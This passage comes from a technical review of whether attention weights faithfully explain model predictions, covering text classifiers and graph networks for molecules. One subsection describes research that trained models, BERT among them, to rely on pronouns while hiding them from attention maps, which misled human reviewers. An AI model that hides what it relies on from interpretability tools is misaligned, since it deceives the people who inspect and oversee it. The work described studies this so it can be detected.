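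The attention order was often better than the random order but clearly worse than the gradient order. In every model that encoded words or sentences in context, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Many decisions changed only after a large fraction of the weights had been removed. In recurrent models that attended to individual words, this could mean removing hundreds of weights, far too many for a useful explanation.

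Context again made a large difference. The decision changed after fewer removals when the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking the inputs by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better, but ranking them by the product of the two often worked better than either.

Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. Later summaries can make this result sound more dramatic. For example, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures", which Serrano and Smith's experiments did not measure.

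### Training whole models with different attention

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) is the main reply to Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides one of several possible explanations, so finding another does not refute it.

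Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of attention in BiLSTM classifiers. The simplest replaces learned attention with equal weights and trains the model again. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They concluded that these datasets cannot be used to test whether attention explains predictions, because the models do not need attention, and dropped the datasets from the later tests.

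The second test trained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary without adversarial training. The weights were fairly stable on SST, but on the diabetes task they varied widely for patients without the diagnosis, which makes the adversarial weights for those patients less remarkable.

The third test used the original model's attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. The weights stayed frozen while that network trained. The table gives the F1 scores, including those of the original model with learned weights and with equal weights.

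| Network and source of weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

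The simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's attention contained information about which words help to predict the label. But a word can help to predict the label without being the one that the BiLSTM relied on. The test therefore supports something closer to the physical claim than to the ranking claim.

The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to reproduce the first model's predictions with different attention. Its training loss was

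TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original model. TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL is a measure of the difference between their weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. Because one set of parameters has to work for every text, this adversary has much less freedom than a separate search for each text.

Such adversaries exist, but how far their attention can diverge depends on the dataset. On IMDb, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905. On the diabetes task, an adversary with a divergence of 0.409 matched the original model's score of 0.775, but the score fell to 0.690 when the divergence rose to 0.646. In most cases, changing the attention reduced accuracy more than the separate searches had suggested. The adversaries' weights were also poor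 guides for the simple network, except on the anemia task, where the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original.

These results block two of Jain and Wallace's inferences. The ease of finding adversarial weights for a single text does not show that a trained model's attention is arbitrary, and adversarial weights are not automatically as good an explanation as the original ones. Three points remain:

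- Attention correlates weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores in BiLSTM models.
- With the rest of the network fixed, many predictions barely depend on which words have the largest weights.
- Two complete models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the last point and advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. Their argument that several explanations can coexist works best for plausible explanations. A faithful explanation still requires showing that the prediction depended on the highlighted words.

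### Hiding words from the attention map

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the training loss:

R = −λ log(1 − αᵀm)

The vector m has a 1 for each word to hide and a 0 for every other word, so αᵀm is the total attention on the hidden words. The penalty grows as this total approaches 1. For models with several heads, the penalty used either the average over heads or the head with the most attention on the hidden words.

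One task was to identify a person's gender from a biography, using labels that depended only on pronouns. An ordinary BiLSTM was 100% accurate and put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns. When training penalised attention to the pronouns, the model was still 100% accurate but put less than a millionth of 1% of its attention on them. A model without access to the pronouns was 63.3% accurate, so the penalised model was still using them.

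The method also worked on BERT. Pruthi and colleagues appended an irrelevant sentence to each film review and used the method to reduce attention to the review itself. The highest share of attention that any head gave the review fell from 96.2% to less than 0.001%, while accuracy stayed above 90%. Reducing attention to the review lowered the accuracy of the two simpler models, however.

The models compensated in different ways. In the BiLSTM, information about the pronouns had already moved into neighbouring vectors, so when Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training, the model still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. A model without an encoder could not move information between vectors, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50%. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, so they could still contribute usefully with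 a tiny weight.

In a small study, three graduate students looked at attention maps from models that predicted whether a person was a physician or a surgeon. All the models used gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention maps, but 0% when they saw maps from models trained to hide its use. They rated the trustworthiness of these manipulated maps at 2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for the originals. The experiment shows that a plausible map can fail to show what a model uses, but it does not measure how often this happens in models that were not trained to hide anything.

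### Later positions and tests on transformers

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the large literature that the debate had produced by then. Some researchers extended the case against attention as explanation. Mohankumar and colleagues, for example, found that shuffling the attention weights of recurrent models had little effect and that punctuation received much of the attention. Others tried to make attention more faithful by keeping each word's vector closer to the word itself, or more plausible by training it to match human judgements. Meister and colleagues found that the intuitive remedy of making attention sparse did not help.

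A third group, Vashishth and colleagues, argued that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on the task. They found that changing the weights has little effect when a model classifies a single text, but significantly reduces performance in translation, in tasks that compare two texts and in self-attention networks. Results from one-layer classifiers may therefore not hold for transformers.

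Researchers also disagreed about how to test explanations. Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other attribution methods and found only slight agreement among them, so they rejected agreement between methods as a test of explanations. Their argument weakens the inference Jain and Wallace drew from gradient correlations, but it has less force against leave-one-out, which directly measures the effect of removing a word. Bibal and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how to evaluate faithfulness, and note that few studies in the debate had examined models with several attention heads.

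The more recent *Contribution Weights* (2026) tests transformers directly, comparing four ways of ranking tokens in language models that solve school mathematics problems. Its proposed measure uses the lengths and directions of the vectors as well as the attention weights. The experimenters removed tokens by setting their value vectors to zero in each layer, then measured how much worse the model predicted the text. The new measure identified important tokens better than raw attention did in every model and dataset tested, at every removal rate. Raw attention is therefore still an inferior way to rank tokens in transformers, at least when better information about the same heads is available.

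*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word they were told to avoid. The average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it did not. Attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over heads, so they could hide a difference in a few heads. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal that does not directly show how a model uses information.

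Researchers still use attention as an explanation, often together with an ablation test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention is one possible explanation, but also removes the most-attended sentences to see whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) first selects the last-layer head that most influences the answer, then uses that head's attention to score tokens, alongside ablation and integrated gradients.

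### What carries over to graphs

The closest equivalent of the early text models is a graph network with an attention readout, which gives each atom one weight. If the rest of the output layer is linear, the calculation for text applies unchanged. An average QM9 molecule has 18 atoms, so its readout weights can then vary in 16 dimensions without changing a predicted energy. An adversarial search would need a limit on how much the predicted energy may change, and the model's average error would be a natural choice.

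The experiments with different encoders suggest that attention becomes a worse guide as the vectors include more context. This probably also applies to graph transformers, because they mix information between atoms. Weights in the first layer may therefore be easier to relate to atoms than weights in the last.

The numerical results do not carry over to graph transformers. Serrano and Smith caution that self-attention and multi-head attention might behave differently from the layers they tested. In a graph transformer, changing an attention weight in an early layer also changes the queries and keys of later layers, so an experimenter has to decide whether to keep the later attention weights fixed.

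Removal tests also need adapting, because deleting an atom can leave an invalid molecule, whereas a text with one word removed is usually still a text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids a similar problem with tokens by leaving them in place and blocking all attention to them, much as Bismuth did with atoms. A model that predicts an energy also has no class to flip, so the test measures the change in energy, which can reveal small effects that a classifier's decision would hide.

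Equal weights and repeated training runs are the easiest controls to apply to graph transformers, since neither requires text input. Brody and colleagues found that networks without attention did slightly better on QM9 than the original graph attention network, so that network would probably do no better there than a version with equal weights.

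## Changing and comparing attention in graph models

Bismuth's test blocked attention to one atom at a time. Other researchers have removed whole attention heads from graph models, added or deleted edges, and masked functional groups. Some have compared the attention of models that reach similar accuracy. Most of these experiments used networks of papers, products or web pages, but a few used molecules.

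### Removing one head at a time

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* recommends using attention pictures to form hypotheses and ablating heads to test them. Chakraborty and Minary (2025) did this for graph transformers in *DARTS-GT*, which is also the name of their model. Its queries come from the node vectors as usual, but its keys and values come from a message-passing network, which an automatic search selects separately for each layer. A key therefore describes an atom together with its surroundings. They compared the model with GraphGPS and a plain graph transformer.

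To ablate a head, they set its output to zero just before the layer joins the outputs of all its heads. They left everything else as it was and did not retrain the model. For a graph G with correct answer y, the Head-deviation of a head is

δ = loss(f₋(G), y) − loss(f(G), y)

where f is the full model and f₋ is the model without that head. A positive δ means that the error rises without the head, and a negative δ means that the head was making this prediction worse. The measure compares errors, not predictions, so it can miss an effect. If removing a head moves a prediction from 0.1 too high to 0.1 too low, the absolute error stays the same and δ is 0.

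Chakraborty and Minary derive two further measures from δ. Specialization is the standard deviation of δ over all heads in all layers:

Specialization(G) = std{δ of every head in every layer}

Specialization measures how unevenly importance is distributed across heads. Four heads with deviations of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 have a Specialization of about 0.2, and four heads with deviations of 0.1 each have a Specialization of 0. The Gini coefficient, which Buterez and colleagues used to measure the concentration of attention, shows how unevenly weights are distributed across atoms or bonds. A head may be indispensable or useless whether it attends to a single atom or evenly to every atom.

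Focus measures whether the important heads attend to the same nodes. Chakraborty and Minary take the few heads with the largest δ and list, for each one, the 10% of nodes that receive the most attention in total. Focus is the average overlap between two such lists:

Focus(G) = average over pairs of heads p, q of |Nₚ ∩ N_q| / |Nₚ ∪ N_q|

where Nₚ is the list for head p. It is 1 if all the lists are identical and 0 if no two lists share a node. The table gives the median over test graphs for two datasets. MolHIV contains about 41,000 molecules, and the task is to predict whether each inhibits HIV. Peptides-struct contains about 15,500 peptides with 151 atoms on average, and the task is to predict several structural properties. Chakraborty and Minary used the top four heads for MolHIV and the top three for Peptides-struct.

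| Dataset | Model | Attention | Specialization | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolHIV | Plain graph transformer | Masked | 0.00063 | 0.533 |
| MolHIV | GraphGPS | Masked | 0.00004 | 0.573 |
| MolHIV | GraphGPS | Global | 0.00009 | 0.111 |
| MolHIV | DARTS-GT | Masked | 0.00124 | 0.555 |
| Peptides-struct | Plain graph transformer | Global | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Peptides-struct | GraphGPS | Global | 0.038 | 0.085 |
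| Peptides-struct | DARTS-GT | Global | 0.044 | 0.129 |

Specialization cannot be compared between the datasets, because the loss is cross-entropy for MolHIV and absolute error for the peptides. Specialization also grows with the size of the deviations. The tiny values for GraphGPS on MolHIV mean that removing any one head barely changed the error, perhaps because the message-passing branch already carried the information. In one 17-atom molecule, every head in the global version had a δ below 0.00000001.

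The Focus values for masked attention are doubtful. The published formula calculates an atom's total by adding up the weights it gives to its own neighbours. Softmax makes those weights sum to 1, so every atom has the same total and there is no top 10%. Unless the software calculates something else, the three values above 0.5 depend on how it breaks ties. The formula for global attention does not have this problem. Two random lists of 10% of the nodes would overlap by about 0.05, so the lists from the important heads in the peptide models overlapped only a little more than they would by chance. Chakraborty and Minary conclude that DARTS-GT is the most consistently interpretable of the three models, but these numbers give that conclusion little support.

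### Prominent attention and important heads

Chakraborty and Minary also report that a picture of a head's attention does not show how important the head is. In their main example, a peptide with 209 nodes, the most important head in GraphGPS (δ = 0.317) concentrated its attention on one node, while a head with more even attention mattered less (δ = 0.113). In the plain graph transformer, the most important head (δ = 0.262) spread its attention widely, and a head that concentrated on one node mattered less (δ = 0.188).

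The example shows that concentrated attention can accompany either higher or lower importance. However, Chakraborty and Minary use "visually prominent" inconsistently, applying it to the evenly coloured head in GraphGPS and to the concentrated one in the plain transformer. They also say the evenly coloured GraphGPS head has minimal impact, although an increase of 0.113 is large for a model whose average error on this dataset is 0.25.

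Chakraborty and Minary's systematic test covers all the test peptides but only the DARTS-GT model. For each peptide, they calculated the rank correlation between each head's δ and the entropy of its attention, which is low when a few nodes receive most of it. The median correlation was 0.167, with a standard deviation of 0.437 and a range from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means that heads with more diffuse attention tended to matter more, though they interpret the sign the other way round. The model has only eight heads on this dataset, so the correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.38 even if δ and entropy were unrelated. The result is good evidence that concentration does not usefully predict importance in this model, but weak evidence for their claim that the relationship changes fundamentally from one peptide to the next.

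The entropy here measures how evenly the total attention received is spread across atoms. If every atom attended only to itself, each atom's weights would be as concentrated as possible, but all atoms would receive the same total, so the entropy would be at its maximum. A measure calculated separately for each attending atom could give a different correlation.

None of these experiments removes a node. Ablating a head shows whether the head matters, but the method identifies important nodes only by how much attention the important heads give them. A node with a large attention weight and a short value vector would therefore be ranked as important even though it contributes little to the head's output. Bismuth's test examines the ranking claim more directly.

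### Adding nodes and edges

In *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) were concerned that small changes to a graph can change the attention map. They studied node classification in networks of products, co-authors and research papers. They added 20 nodes and 20 edges to each graph, then adjusted the new nodes' features to disrupt the model as much as possible. They call this perturbation slight, but it is a deliberate attack rather than random noise.

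On Amazon-Photo, a network of 7,650 products, the attack reduced the F1 score of a graph attention network from 0.82 to 0.24, but that of a graph transformer only from 0.85 to 0.81. The graph attention network's drop is hard to reconcile with the attack as described. Twenty edges lead to at most 20 existing products, each with about 31 neighbours on average. A two-layer network would pass the new information to only about 8% of the products, too few to explain the drop. The attack was probably larger, or the network deeper, than the paper states.

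Hu and colleagues measured the shift in attention with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, divided by the number of edges. The result was 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the graph attention network and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the graph transformer. This division makes the values tiny, so only comparisons between them are informative.

To make attention more stable, one method replaces the original weights w with new weights w̃ that should meet four conditions. In these conditions, V is the share of the k largest weights that two sets of weights have in common, D is the difference between two predictions, and ρ is any change to the weights up to a chosen size.

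- The new attention highlights mostly the same edges as the original: V(w̃, w) ≥ β₁.
- The highlighted edges stay mostly the same when the weights change a little: V(w̃, w̃ + ρ) ≥ β₂.
- The predictions stay close to the original ones: D(y(w̃), y(w)) ≤ α₁.
- The predictions stay close when the weights change a little: D(y(w̃), y(w̃ + ρ)) ≤ α₂.

Training minimises the sum of four losses, one for each condition. Hu and colleagues call the result Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation, or FGAI. They set k to about half the number of edges, so two random rankings would already share about half of their top k edges. The first two conditions therefore guarantee little about the few edges a reader would notice in a picture.

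On Amazon-Photo, FGAI reduced the shift in attention by about 80% for the graph attention network and about 28% for the graph transformer. After the attack, the two models' F1 scores were 0.86 and 0.87, respectively.

Hu and colleagues also removed edges to test whether the most-attended ones matter, which stability alone would not show. They deleted between 0% and 50% of all edges in order of attention, recorded how many correctly classified nodes stayed correct, and fitted a straight line to the results. F⁺-slope is the slope of this line when the most-attended edges are removed first, and F⁻-slope is the slope when the least-attended edges are removed first. If attention ranks edges well, F⁺-slope should be steep and F⁻-slope nearly flat. The table gives the size of each slope on Amazon-Photo.

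| Model | F⁺, original graph | F⁻, original graph | F⁺, attacked graph | F⁻, attacked graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 1.28 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| Graph attention network with FGAI | 1.21 | 0.26 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Graph transformer | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Graph transformer with FGAI | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

On the original graph, the ordinary models already did well and FGAI made little difference. On the attacked graph, removing the least-attended edges made the ordinary graph attention network more accurate, so those edges had been affecting its predictions considerably. With FGAI, the slopes stayed nearly the same as before the attack.

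However, the number of neighbours each node has confounds these metrics. They rank all the edges in the network together, and a node divides its attention among its neighbours. A node with two neighbours gives each about half, while a node with 100 gives each about a hundredth. Removing the most-attended edges first therefore isolates nodes with few neighbours, and removing the least-attended edges first takes edges from nodes with many. The same asymmetry would appear if each node weighted its neighbours equally. Hu and colleagues did not test equal weights, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the slopes comes from learned attention.

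### Is stability evidence of faithfulness?

Hu and colleagues argue that an explanation should stay stable under small perturbations but change when important features change substantially. This is reasonable when the model's computation stays the same. If a tiny change to a graph leaves the computation almost unchanged but rearranges the attribution map, at least one of the two maps must be misleading.

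But an unfaithful explanation can also be stable. A map that ranked edges alphabetically by label would stay the same however the features changed, but it would explain nothing. A faithful explanation also has to change when a perturbation changes what the model computes. The attack on the graph attention network changed most of its predictions, so the shift in attention may have accurately reflected the network's use of different information. In that case, the problem would be the network's lack of robustness rather than its attention map.

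Stable attention does not guarantee good predictions. Hu and colleagues used layer normalisation, a standard technique, as a baseline. On Amazon-Photo, it made the graph attention network's attention about as stable as FGAI did, but the network's F1 score was only 0.44 even before the attack.

FGAI's fourth condition also works against using attention as an explanation. It rewards predictions that barely change when the attention weights change, and Jain and Wallace counted this insensitivity as evidence that attention does not explain predictions. They changed the weights much more than FGAI considers, so a model could satisfy the condition and still depend on its attention, but training towards the condition cannot strengthen that dependence. The edge-removal test is better evidence of faithfulness than any of the four conditions because it measures how predictions change when the highlighted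 edges are removed.

### Similar accuracy, different attention

El and colleagues compared attention across models without changing it. They combined each model's attention matrices into a single "attention graph" by averaging the heads within a layer and multiplying the layers together. For two layers this is

A = A₂A₁

This is attention rollout without the identity term, so it leaves out the residual connections. El and colleagues acknowledge that the product also misses the nonlinear steps between layers, and that a single matrix may oversimplify what the heads do. Their models had at most two layers of two heads.

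They then tested whether attention recovers the input graph in seven networks of research papers, Wikipedia articles or university web pages. They kept only the largest weights, choosing a threshold that left about as many links as the original graph had edges, and scored the match with F1. Models with unrestricted attention scored below 4% on all seven networks, while models with a bias towards nearby nodes scored between 28% and 86%.

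The unrestricted models' low scores are not very surprising, because these models received the nodes' features but no information about the edges, so they would have had to infer the graph. On Cora, a citation network with 2,708 papers, a random choice of links would score about 0.14%, and the models scored between 0.13% and 0.38%. They evidently could do their task without reconstructing the citations, but they were less accurate than models that used the graph (69% compared with about 85%). The bias in the biased models comes from the graph itself, which partly accounts for their scores. Most molecular transformers receive the bonds in some form, so their attention could resemble the molecular graph for the same reason.

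The second finding is that models with similar accuracy can distribute attention in very different ways. This holds for the three networks of university web pages, where the two-layer, two-head models had these accuracies:

| Network | Biased attention | Unrestricted attention |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.70 ± 0.06 |
| Texas | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.77 ± 0.08 |
| Wisconsin | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.03 |

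Nodes attended mainly to themselves in the biased models, while nearly all nodes in the unrestricted models attended to the same few "reference nodes". El and colleagues suggest that the unrestricted models classify a node by comparing it with the reference nodes, but they did not test this by ablation. BERT gives its separator token a great deal of attention but takes little information from it, and the unrestricted models could likewise take little information from the reference nodes.

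These results do not count against attention as an explanation of an individual model. A faithful explanation describes how one model reaches its predictions, so if two models work differently, the same attention map cannot be faithful to both.

The results are a problem for anyone who treats a model's attention as a discovery about the data. If two equally accurate models highlight different nodes, their accuracy cannot show which nodes determine the label. A chemist who uses an attention map to learn which atoms determine a property faces the same problem.

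Different attention maps also do not prove that the models compute different things, because different weights can produce the same output. Models with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. The web-page networks have only 183 to 251 nodes, with 30% used for testing, and two models with the same score could be right about different pages. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models provided a stricter comparison, because they were trained to match the original model's individual predictions. Comparing several runs of one architecture would also help by showing how much attention varies when the design stays the same.

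### Attention, masking and gradients on molecules

*Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* compares two molecular models that differ only in how they calculate attention scores. One uses GATv2, and the other uses a simulated quantum circuit. To examine the models, the paper applies attention weights and integrated gradients to verubecestat, a drug candidate for Alzheimer's disease, and substructure masking to its benchmark datasets, so readers cannot compare all three methods on one molecule.

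Verubecestat inhibits the enzyme BACE1, and the models predict how strongly a molecule does so. Both models gave high attention to verubecestat's fluoropyridine ring, which occupies a pocket of the enzyme. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients of the output along a path from a reference input to the actual one, gave the ring's fluorine-bearing part a positive score in the quantum model and a negative score in GATv2. Experiments on related compounds had shown that adding the fluorine strengthens binding, so the quantum model had the right sign. A chemist looking only at attention would not have seen that the models disagreed about the ring's effect.

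The quantum model also gave high attention to a second fluorine-bearing ring. This matched experiments, which had found that the ring's fluorine increases potency about fivefold, but integrated gradients gave that fluorine a zero or negative score in both models. Without an ablation on verubecestat, it is unclear whether the models' predictions failed to reflect the fluorine's real effect or integrated gradients misrepresented how the models used it. The choice of reference input can also affect the integrated gradients scores.

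The paper's masking method runs the whole network, sets the final vectors of a functional group to zero at the readout, and subtracts the new prediction from the original to get a score. A positive score means the group raised the prediction. The table gives representative scores for ESOL, a dataset of solubility in water.

| Functional group | GATv2 | Quantum model |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxyl | 0.41 | 0.48 |
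| Trifluoromethyl | −1.02 | −1.09 |
| tert-Butyl | −0.61 | −0.52 |
| Amide | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Methyl ester | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Each group's score has the same sign in every model, and the signs make chemical sense, since polar groups tend to raise solubility and nonpolar ones lower it. The size of the effect differs between models, especially for the amide and the ester. Over whole datasets, the scores of some functional groups ranged from negative to positive depending on the rest of the molecule.

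Masking at the readout avoids creating an invalid molecule, but it removes the group only partly. By then, information about the group has spread to neighbouring atoms, whose vectors remain, and the group's own vectors contain information about those neighbours. Pruthi and colleagues had the same problem with pronouns in text.

### What ablation cannot settle

An ablation alters a model's input or internal state and measures how the model responds. The altered input or state may be unlike anything in the model's training, so the error may rise because of that unfamiliarity rather than because important information is missing. This may be why removing the top fragments from BBBP molecules pushed Yang and Daescu's model below the score for guessing. Setting a head's output to zero raises the same concern, because the head may never produce zeros in normal use.

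Several methods reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. An experimenter can replace a head's output with its average, which is at least a typical value. Training with dropout, which sets random values to zero, makes some removals more like the conditions the model was trained under. Hu and colleagues used an attention dropout rate of 0.6, so their models were often trained with weights missing, but not with the largest ones systematically removed. An experimenter can also retrain the model without the part being tested, but this produces a different model, which may have learned to do without it.

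Other heads may also compensate for the one removed. Suppose two heads carry the same information and either one is enough. Removing one leaves the prediction unchanged, so both have a Head-deviation of 0, although removing both would ruin the prediction. A head with a low Head-deviation may therefore still have contributed to the prediction, even though the model can do without it.

Measuring effects separately can also overstate their total. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated groups of heads in language models. In four of the models, the effect of removing the five heads most active in continuing repeated text, added to the effect of removing the rest of their group, was much larger than the effect of removing the whole group. This can happen when heads work in a chain, because removing any one head breaks the chain, and each then appears responsible for the whole effect.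 Individual scores therefore cannot be added up to divide a prediction among heads or atoms.

Testing heads in combination would reveal both patterns, but there are too many combinations to test them all. The DARTS-GT model for MolHIV has 32 heads, which form 496 pairs and more than four billion subsets.

Some problems come from the experiment itself. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that code can intervene at the wrong point in the network and so remove something other than the intended head. Accuracy is also a poor measure near its limits, because it cannot show further damage once a model is reduced to guessing. The paper recommends controls on held-out data to separate a repeatable effect from general disruption. For an attention map of a molecule, a suitable control would remove random atoms that match the highlighted ones in element and number of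 bonds. Bismuth compared the most-attended atom with a random one, which controls for the disruption of losing any atom but not for the possibility that attention favours certain elements or well-connected atoms.

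## Tests on graphs whose important parts are known

Ablation can put a model in conditions that did not occur in training. Another kind of test controls the labels and leaves the trained model unchanged. A researcher chooses a rule, such as "positive if the molecule contains a benzene ring", labels every graph by it and trains a model on the labels. The atoms that satisfy the rule then serve as an independent reference for which parts of the graph matter. Researchers can compare attention weights, or any other scores for atoms or bonds, with this reference.

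### Scoring an attribution with AUROC

Most of these studies measure the match with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Yang and Daescu used the same measure for predictions, where it compares molecules. Here it compares the atoms within a molecule. It is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant atom has a higher score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one:

AUROC = (1 / |P||N|) Σᵢ Σⱼ c(sᵢ, sⱼ)

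The sums run over the relevant atoms i in P and the irrelevant atoms j in N, and s is an atom's score. The function c is 1 if sᵢ is larger than sⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Suppose two relevant atoms score 0.5 and 0.2, and four irrelevant atoms score 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The first relevant atom scores higher than all four irrelevant atoms and the second scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or about 0.88. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means irrelevant atoms tend to score higher than relevant ones.

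AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so nearly equal weights and highly concentrated weights get the same AUROC if they rank the atoms the same way. A picture of the weights can also be misleading despite a high AUROC when the relevant part is small. If one atom in a molecule of 35 is relevant, an AUROC of 0.85 means that about five irrelevant atoms have higher scores.

### Whether attention learns the right nodes

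In *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019) studied attention that gives each node a single weight, as an attention readout does. Their networks could also discard nodes with low weights. In the Colors task, a network counts the green nodes in a graph, so the reference weights divide the attention equally among those nodes. In Triangles, it counts triangles, and a node's reference weight is proportional to the number of triangles that contain it. In the third task, it recognises handwritten digits from graphs of up to 75 image patches, and the relevant patches are those that contain any ink.

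Some networks were trained on the labels alone, and others with an extra loss that pulled the attention towards the reference. For networks with no attention, a node's score was the change in the prediction when only that node was removed. The table gives the range of average AUROC over the main networks in each group.

| Task | Attention, labels only | Attention, trained on reference | Node removal, no attention |
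|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 0.67–0.79 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Triangles | 0.63–0.77 | 0.76–0.97 | 0.77–0.79 |
| Digits | 0.52–0.78 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.71–0.72 |

On Colors, removing nodes from the graphs given to a network without attention identified the green nodes almost perfectly, while ordinary learned attention often missed them. Results also varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. On the digits, the standard deviations were between 0.31 and 0.37, so some runs must have ranked the patches well and others nearly backwards.

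Much of this variation came from the random starting values of the attention parameters. In 100 runs on Colors, Knyazev and colleagues compared the starting attention vector with the ideal one, which responds only to green. Networks that started close to the ideal could reach high accuracy, but the team never saw a network recover from a poor start. This is because an attention weight multiplies both a node's vector and the gradient passing back through it. If the starting weights are largest on the wrong nodes, the rest of the network learns mainly from those nodes, which reinforces the error. With supervised attention, a poor start only slowed training. Without supervision, a deeper attention network also helped, raising the average AUROC to 0.91 on Colors and 0.92 on the digits.

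High accuracy did not guarantee correct attention. One network trained on the labels alone was 100% accurate on Colors graphs like those in its training set, but its attention had an average AUROC of only 0.79. On larger graphs, its accuracy fell to 11%, compared with 86% for the same design with supervised attention.

Real datasets don't label which parts of a graph are important, so Knyazev and colleagues trained a second network's attention to match the removal scores from a network without attention. This raised the AUROC to nearly 1.00 on Colors, 0.88 on Triangles and 0.97 on the digits. The method assumes that removal scores are a more reliable guide to importance than attention.

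A graph transformer has many heads and usually keeps all its nodes, so it may depend less on its starting values than these networks did.

### Attention and gradient methods on molecules

Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, made the comparison with molecules. Their four classification tasks were to detect benzene or a combination of groups, such as a fluoride and a carbonyl. For each combination, they balanced the dataset so that molecules with both groups, only the first, only the second and neither were equally common. If a molecule contained the relevant group twice, they accepted either copy or both as the correct answer and kept the best score. They also included a solubility-related value that a published formula calculates from atom types, and three node-classification tasks on artificial graphs.

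They trained four types of network, including the graph attention network, in many configurations and kept the most accurate 10%, all more than 95% accurate. The methods that matched the references best across tasks were integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM), which applies the weights of the final output layer to each node's last vector. Attention performed poorly, and most other methods did worse on the graph attention network than on simpler networks.

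The way Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues turned attention into node scores may have contributed. They averaged the weights over layers and gave half of each edge's score to each of its two nodes. The weights a node uses to gather information always sum to 1, so nodes' scores differ only because of how much attention they receive, and a node with more neighbours tends to receive more. If every heavy atom in ethanol divides its attention equally among itself and its neighbours, the middle carbon scores 1.17 and the two end atoms 0.92 each, so the middle carbon looks most important even though the attention is uniform. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried only one way to convert attention into an attribution and that a better one might improve the result.

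### GAtt and the computation tree

Shin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, proposed a better conversion for graph attention networks, called GAtt. They start from the computation tree, which shows every route by which information reaches a target node. The target is the root. Its children are the nodes it attends to in the last layer, including itself, and their children are the nodes they attend to in the layer before. A two-layer network has two levels below the root.

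The same edge can appear in the tree several times. An edge that ends at the target appears once in the last layer and again in the first, because the target also passes its own first-layer vector to itself. An edge further away may appear only once, and its information loses weight at each later step. Averaging an edge's weights over the layers leaves out both effects. It also gives an edge the same score for every target, even targets the edge cannot influence.

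GAtt finds each appearance of an edge, multiplies its attention weight by the weights on the rest of the path to the target, and adds up the results. In matrix form, the score of the edge from node i to node j for target v is

φᵛ(i→j) = Σₘ [A_L A_{L−1} ⋯ A_{m+1}]ᵥⱼ [Aₘ]ⱼᵢ

where Aₘ is the attention matrix of layer m, with a row for each receiving node, and the sum runs over all L layers. The first factor measures how much of node j's vector after layer m reaches the target. For the last layer there are no later matrices, so this factor is 1 if j is the target and 0 otherwise. Attention rollout also multiplies along paths, but it scores the input nodes, whereas GAtt scores the edges.

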